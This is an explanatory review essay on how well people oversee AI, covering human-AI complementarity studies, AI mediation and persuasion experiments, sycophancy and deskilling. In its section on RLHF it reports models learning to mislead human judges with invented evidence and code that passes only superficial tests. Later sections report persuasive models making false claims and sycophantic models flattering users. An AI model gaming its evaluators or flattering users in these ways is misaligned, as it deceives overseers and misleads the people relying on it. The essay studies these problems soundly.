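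The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it would be wrong. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent. The researchers used the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3 per cent. The gain was small because people's 11-point advantage applied to only 15 per cent of the set.

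They then tried nine kinds of help for people judging the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so it helped little overall. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked best, raising individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's verdict, which people did not see, was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

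Majority verdicts from people with this help brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent, so the team clearly beat the AI. Two details probably make the result look better than it is. The researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences they used to report accuracy, although a range of cut-offs gave some gain. Some of the people given the quotations had also practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, experienced people without help brought the combined system to 90.3 per cent, so practice could explain a good part of the improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent.

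Two later projects tested whether the result extends beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined nine existing tests, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting liars, and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on eight tests closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as recognising a dangerous plan or a deceptive answer. The table gives accuracy before anyone received help. The last row shows how accurate the combined answers would be if the right one were always picked whenever either the people or the AI had it.

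| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Combined, using confidence to choose | 89.3% | 69.3% | No consistent gain |
| Perfect referee | Not reported | About 78% | 78.0% |

In both newer projects, people knew many answers the AI didn't, enough to add 9 to 13 percentage points. Almost none of this reached the combined score, because there was no reliable way to tell when to prefer the people's answers. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and source of answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, the combined score averaged 0.3 points below the score of the people or the AI, whichever was higher.

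Help from the AI often made people worse at answering the questions it got wrong, where their judgement was most needed. Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority verdict of three people was right 36.7 per cent of the time without help and 20.6 per cent with it. Per 100 questions, people could have corrected about 13 of Sonnet's mistakes without help but only about 7 with it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5 and 61.7 per cent, because help also made people agree with Sonnet more often when it was right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss.

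The same happened with a second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and left people the parts it was unsure of. It seldom left them much; on a test of cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself. Shi and colleagues didn't assign people to the different kinds of help at random, so some of the differences may be due to who took part. But the drop in corrected mistakes is large, appears with both kinds of help, and fits Jain and colleagues' finding about showing verdicts.

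Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions where one of the AI's suggestions was worth adopting, and people did not clearly get better at catching its errors.

The share of the AI's mistakes that people catch is a more useful measure of oversight than the team's total score. Pooling the AI's knowledge with people's can raise the total, but a reviewer's job is to catch its errors. By this measure, most of the help that experimenters have tested does little or does harm. The main exception is showing people evidence without a verdict.

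### When approval and correctness part

In all these experiments the AI's answers stayed the same while people judged them, but training changes answers towards whatever the judges approve of. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly.

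Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right, and the researchers compared their judgements with the answer key. People approved more answers after the models were trained, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. If 50 out of 100 answers were wrong, a rise of 24 points would mean that people approved 12 more wrong answers, which would raise the approval score by 12 points with no change in quality.

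Although nobody had asked them to, the trained models learned to back wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and to argue more consistently for them. They also wrote code that was harder to read, and their programs failed in general but passed the simple tests that a hurried reviewer was likely to run. Approval was a proxy for correctness, and in this experiment the two diverged, as Goodhart's law predicts.

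The result is less secure than it first appeared. Other researchers who examined the published code argued in 2025 that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. Their criticism is mainly about how readily ordinary training produces misleading answers, and it gives no reason to think that hurried people can see through such answers.

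More persuasive AI made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates but less accurate in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Each debater faced an opponent who could quote the passage it had left out, whereas nobody challenged the models' answers in Wen's experiment. The time limit also mattered, and real reviewers often work under one. A reviewer with an hour and a good set of tests would presumably have caught more of the faulty programs, but at many times the cost per answer.

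### Comparing one generation of models with the next

A single experiment can show how well people judge a particular AI, but not whether their judgement improves as fast as AI does. The ideal study would give the same kind of people the same kind of task with each new generation of AI, and record what share of the AI's mistakes they catch. No such series exists, so comparisons have to draw on studies that differ in more than the AI they test.

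| | Earlier systems | Later systems |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with AI, compared with physicians without | No clear gain with GPT-4 in diagnosis | Modest gain with GPT-5.4 in treatment plans |
| Physicians with AI, compared with AI alone | Below | Below the leading models |
| Pooled experiments, people with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pooled experiments, people with AI compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

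Amplification has persisted through several generations of AI. People with AI have not caught up with AI alone in any of these rows. The results are consistent with people falling behind but don't prove it, because the tasks changed along with the models. The physicians, for example, had also gained from GPT-4 on a treatment task.

Human reviewers can improve, as AI models do. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiment, unaided individuals improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences, apparently through practice. By the last round, the quotations no longer helped people, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them measurably worse. Help that works for beginners can therefore hold them back once they have more practice, so designers have to keep testing it with both the current AI and the current reviewers.

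More accurate AI also leaves less room for people to contribute. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3 per cent of the time. Even a perfect partner could have added only 1.7 points, so Xu and colleagues left that test out of their combined scores. Shi and colleagues rejected many candidate tests because models already did too well on them, including one on hidden flaws in programs, where a model scored 95.8 per cent. Published results on complementarity therefore come increasingly from tasks that researchers chose because AI still fails at them. These results probably overstate how much people would add across all the work that AI does.

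A small number of remaining mistakes is reassuring only if those mistakes are harmless or easy to find. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer has to look for the error among 999 correct ones, and will probably be less alert by the end. Few experiments last long enough to test for this decline in alertness, because most participants worked for only an hour or two.

### What an answer key leaves out

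All of these experiments need an answer that somebody already knows or that later events reveal. They are therefore good evidence about finding facts and checking work, but they cover only tasks that people already know how to mark. The marking rules also contain decisions that the experiments can't test. Wu and colleagues, for example, told their specialists to rate harm to the patient and ignore cost. But when a health service with a fixed budget pays for one patient's scan, it has less to spend on other patients, so a plan that scores well could still be a poor use of resources.

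Answer keys based on people's preferences have a similar limit. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, raters judged which of two chatbot replies the person in the original conversation had preferred. A rater could match that preference perfectly without learning whether the reply helped the person.

Dividing a task into checkable parts can leave out the purpose of the task. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain ones to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual searches, but did not improve it on the three tests of deception. The researchers think this is probably because the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether one speaker was trying to deceive the other, so people could answer them all correctly and still miss the deception.

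## Experiments on AI and questions of value

Two residents may agree on every fact about police stops of pedestrians, including how many burglaries the stops prevent, and still disagree about whether officers should make more of them. An experimenter who gives one resident an AI assistant can see whether her opinion changes, but has no answer key to show whether it has improved.

Researchers can instead measure things that tend to go with good judgement about values. These measures are proxies too, and a system trained on any of them could learn to raise the score without improving anyone's judgement.

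### Substitutes for an answer key

Accurate beliefs are the easiest substitute to measure. A resident who thinks that police stops prevent half of all burglaries, when the real figure is one in fifty, can't weigh the benefit against the harm. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches did. But a system trained to raise quiz scores might teach a resident a great deal about burglary and nothing about the people police stop. A broader quiz would reveal the gap, though whoever writes it has to decide which facts matter.

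Researchers can also check whether someone's views are consistent. Suppose the resident accepts random breath tests for drivers but objects to random stops of pedestrians. An assistant could point out the tension, and she might answer that drivers are more dangerous, or change her mind about one of the cases. Consistency alone doesn't determine which view she should change. Someone who cares only about the number of index crimes has no such conflict to resolve, so a system trained to produce consistency might push people towards simple views instead of good ones.

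The economist Bryan Caplan suggested testing whether people understand their opponents by asking them to write the other side's case so well that its supporters can't tell it from one of their own. A person who passes at least knows what she is rejecting. But an AI assistant could coach her to repeat the right phrases, or write the case for her, and then passing would be weak evidence that she understood it.

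The most demanding substitute is endorsement after reflection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. People start with judgements about particular cases, such as the wrongness of slavery, and look for general principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and continue until their principles and judgements fit together. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

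Nobody ever quite finishes this process, so an experimenter would have to choose a time, perhaps a month later, to ask whether people still hold their new view. A system trained on their answers could do well by making them fond of the view, or by keeping them away from anything that might make them doubt it. The order in which an assistant raises cases could also lead the same person to different views, and she might sincerely endorse whichever one she reached.

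Most experiments have measured something simpler than any of these, such as whether people approve of a statement, how much their opinions change, or how sure they feel.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments on AI and group deliberation come from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes statements for a group to agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. It works as a "caucus mediator", which collects each person's views privately and then makes a proposal to everyone.

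Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each.

1. Each person wrote a short private opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election using those predictions.
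4. Members rated and ranked the statements that came out of this process, and a real election chose a winner.
5. Members wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system used them to draft revised statements, which the group ranked again.
6. Members chose between the winning original statement and the winning revision.

The voting rule stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. In a group of five, three members might each prefer a different version of nearly the same statement, while two prefer a rival. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes, although most of the group liked it less.

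Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They trained one member of each group, none of them a professional mediator, to write group statements and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

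The criticisms improved the statements. Members preferred the revised statement between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a revision simply because they worked on it, so the researchers also had the machine write some revisions without the criticisms, and groups ranked these lower.

### How views moved

Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their positions before and after the discussion. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of people on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points (80 minus 20). Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together.

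This effect may come from the method more than from the AI. When a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members converged in a similar way.

The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, more often than the minority, which grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Minority opinions still received at least proportional weight in the statements. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group, and by the researchers' measure of the text, their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revisions.

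The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements explained these shifts.

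It is harder to say whether the participants judged better afterwards. The developers had trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, so the 56 per cent preference shows that it did what it was trained to do. The machine did not check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. If every member of a group had the same false belief about prisons, the machine could have written a popular statement based on it. The experiments come closest to testing one of the substitutes for an answer key, whether people took account of opposing views, because a good compromise needs both sides. However, the machine did most of the work of taking those views into account.

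### Critics and later work

Some critics object to the target itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on AI-supported deliberation, summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think people should steer a discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing a target, training data and voting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of political questions.

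Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They say a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they haven't resolved. This is a reasonable use of the machine, but in their experiments they counted it as a success when members' positions converged, which is different from describing a disagreement fairly.

Other critics are more concerned about what the process leaves out. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the rounds of criticism move people past their first thoughts, but notes that participants can't interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI to support the human and relational side of democratic participation. A resident who hears a neighbour describe being searched on the way to work may learn something that a balanced paragraph would not convey.

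AI can also help while leaving the conversation to people. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) had Americans who disagreed about gun control talk in pairs online, and gave some of them AI suggestions for rephrasing their messages more politely. Participants reported better conversations and became more willing to respect the other side's view, but their opinions on gun policy did not change. This result would count as a failure by the Habermas Machine's measure of agreement, but it may still be an improvement in judgement if the participants understood what divided them.

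Later work has produced more designs than trials. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of achieving wide participation, equality and careful deliberation together. A referendum includes everybody equally but involves little deliberation, while a good citizens' assembly can't include a whole country. AI tools might ease this conflict, though the essay notes that researchers have done relatively little to test whether they work.

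*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a faster mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and it proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save a lot of time, but much of the value of deliberation is that people change their minds for reasons they have followed. If a representative changes its position and the person it represents never learns why, her own judgement hasn't improved and she has less of a part in the decision.

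### When the AI takes a side

Other experiments give an AI a position, which a mediator is not supposed to have, and measure how much it changes people's views.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Each person then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers told to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the AI's claims and rated nearly all of them as true. Conspiracy theories make factual claims, so this is good evidence that a persuasive AI can correct factual beliefs that people need to judge other questions. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

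*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes an AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. They also used a model with web search to check the AI's claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

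Models were more persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it would be.

The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. The table compares an average set-up with the researchers' estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. The last two rows are calculated from the two above them.

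| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points out of 100) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

People who talked to the most persuasive AI therefore heard about three times as many true claims as usual and about seven times as many false ones. Supporters could cite this as evidence that the AI informed people, and critics could cite it as evidence that the AI misled them.

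The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model prompted to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues bears on Christiano's distinction between persuading people and helping them find out what is true. They trained one model to predict which of another model's replies would change a listener's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. In open models without a developer's own fine-tuning, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy. But training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them reliably more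 persuasive, so the effect on accuracy depends on how developers try to make a model persuasive.

### Experts against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Listeners in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI, without being told which. The best of the debaters, canvassers and winners of an earlier online persuasion tournament could earn prizes of up to £1,000, while ordinary people could earn only a £10 bonus. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

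| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

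Speed and volume explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. A spoken debate might give a different result, since neither side could deliver 300 words almost instantly. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so a friend or family doctor might have done better than the debaters.

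The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. The researchers gave people £1 and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7p, and the AI increased them by about 21p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared. One conversation therefore had little lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every week, and these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

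The coaching used AI to try to raise human ability, but people still did worse than the AI. However, it trained people to persuade. Someone judging an AI's work needs to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, and nobody coached the listeners to do that.

### Telling information from manipulation

Good teachers and good propagandists both present a lot of relevant evidence quickly and in clear language, and measuring how much a listener's opinion changes can't distinguish between them. In these experiments the researchers assigned the AI its position, so its success at persuading people can't show that the position was right.

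Listeners' reports don't reliably separate true claims from false ones either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as closely linked to false claims as to true ones. A company that trained a chatbot on users' reports of how much they had learned would have the same problem as one that trained it on their approval.

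Independent fact-checking catches false claims that listeners miss, but it doesn't catch omissions. For example, an AI could argue for more police stops for ten minutes using only accurate burglary figures. To detect such omissions, researchers can list the main considerations on both sides and count how many from each side the AI raises.

Another check is to have the same AI argue the opposite case to similar people. If it moves them as far towards a false belief as towards a true one, its persuasiveness is not evidence that its claims are true. A researcher who ran only the debunking version of the conspiracy experiments might conclude that AI arguments naturally favour the truth. Having both sides address the same listener, as in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, makes flaws in the weaker case easier to spot.

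Researchers could also tell listeners afterwards which claims were false and what the AI had left out, then ask for their opinion again. If a listener's view stays the same, there is more reason to consider it their own. Simply asking again after a few months is a poorer test, because a false belief can last as long as a true one.

On a question of value, an AI could pass all these checks and still influence how much weight a listener gives to safety or to being left alone, which no fact-check covers. People can at least ask whether the AI showed how it weighed these values, so that they could disagree with the weighting.

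### Sycophantic advice

A sycophantic AI takes the user's position, so it doesn't need one of its own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87 per cent.

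The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. A model choosing at random would have done so in 50 per cent, so the figure shows disagreement with the forum but not necessarily flattery. The forum's verdict is also a proxy for the right answer, since its members heard only one side of the story.

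Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person in a quarrel whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. The table shows the difference sycophancy made, on seven-point scales.

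| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. Neither a warmer tone nor the label measurably changed these results. Lee explains in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions". In an earlier version of their paper, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. By one of the better standards for judging values, that is a loss regardless of who was right in the quarrel.

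Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. According to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, they rated both kinds of AI as equally objective. People can't correct for flattery they don't notice, and developers who train AI on their ratings will tend to make it more sycophantic.

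These experiments support only limited conclusions about judgement, for two reasons. First, every participant received AI advice, so the non-sycophantic AI may have caused part of the difference by urging people to apologise. Second, willingness to repair a relationship is a good sign in most quarrels, but not all. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

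### Why flattery did not always harden opinions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. Some chatbots had instructions to be especially sycophantic.

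The ordinary chatbot flattered people, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed beforehand, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. The extra-sycophantic chatbot cancelled most of it, but people who talked to that chatbot did not end up further apart than those who had no conversation.

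The likely reason is that even a biased list of arguments contains some that people hadn't thought of. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. In decisions without one, Conlon and Schwardmann could not measure how well people chose. Participants felt more confident that they had chosen well, but Cheng's participants also felt more confident. Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement. If a generous person and a selfish one both talk to a chatbot and then give similar amounts, one of them may have become a worse judge of what to give.

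The two teams also seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy, but this may be because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one, which users found less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that was willing to say the user was wrong. Both results fit if people like about as much flattery as current models provide, in which case developers have little market incentive to add or remove it. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

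The kind of decision probably matters as well. A new argument can easily change people's minds about a hypothetical investment because they have little pride at stake. In a quarrel with a sister, they are defending themselves, and the argument they haven't considered is often their sister's.

Flattery may also affect whom people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The change was associated with feeling understood, but not with feeling more certain. The effect is small, but friends and family are the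 people most likely to know the other side of a quarrel.

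## Studies of what assistance does to unaided skill

Someone who can't judge a piece of work without AI can't check the AI independently. They can ask a second AI, but that helps little if both systems make the same mistakes. In the oversight experiments, people improved on the AI's answers only where they had knowledge the AI lacked. If long use of AI reduces that knowledge, people will be less able to correct the AI's mistakes.

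Losing some skills hardly matters. Someone who has forgotten how to multiply on paper, for example, can still reject 2,984 as the answer to 347 × 86, because 300 × 80 is already 24,000. Checking depends most on the skills that let a person notice a wrong result and find out why it is wrong.

Suppose the auditor who found ten misclassified robberies a day by hand and forty with software has now used the software for a year. One day it breaks down, and the auditor finds only seven. That fall from ten to seven is deskilling. A colleague who has always had the software finds four that day, because he never acquired the skill. Both find forty on ordinary days, so their manager can't see either problem. To detect deskilling, researchers need to test people without AI before and after they use it. They also need a similar group who learned without AI for comparison, to detect whether people who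 learned with it failed to acquire the skill.

### People who are still learning

The clearest evidence on learning comes from a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about fifty mathematics classes there, with nearly 1,000 pupils, in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems with no notes or laptop.

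The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. One group had their books and notes. A second had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was given the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was told to offer hints without revealing the answer. The table shows average scores out of 100, based on the researchers' estimates of each program's effect.

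| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without lowering exam scores, but pupils who used it learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed pupils mainly because they used it as a crutch. The message pupils sent most often was "What is the answer?" The researchers found no clear sign that it harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes. It gave correct answers to the practice problems only 51 per cent of the time, but pupils did not clearly do worse in the exam on the kinds of problem it most often got wrong.

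The pupils also misjudged their own progress. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, short tasks that required a Python library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which programmers have to do when they check an AI's work. The assisted group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance.

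How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Programmers who handed over the whole task, or kept asking the AI to fix their errors, scored poorly. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better. But the programmers chose these methods themselves, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners.

### Experienced doctors

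The pupils and programmers were still learning the skills they practised. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. In the three months before the AI arrived, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined with the AI off, a fall of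 6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

A clinic can still gain overall from AI that makes its doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain and the loss in unaided detection both applied to one clinic, it would find adenomas in more patients than before once it used AI in about 43 per cent of examinations. Patients examined without AI would be worse off, though perhaps not by much, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

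The fall may also have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed. The earlier period ran mostly through the autumn and the later one through the winter, and *Augmentation or erosion?* says that seasonal differences or a change in the kinds of patient could have contributed. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable, but unusually high rates also tend to fall by chance.

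Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
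|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI. Between the first period and the last, five doctors improved, six got worse and two stayed the same.

These results and the Polish ones could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

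### Essays and brain activity

The study that attracted most public attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), used a less direct measure. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated. According to *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review of research in this area, participants who later switched from ChatGPT to unaided writing still showed weaker engagement and couldn't accurately recall what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

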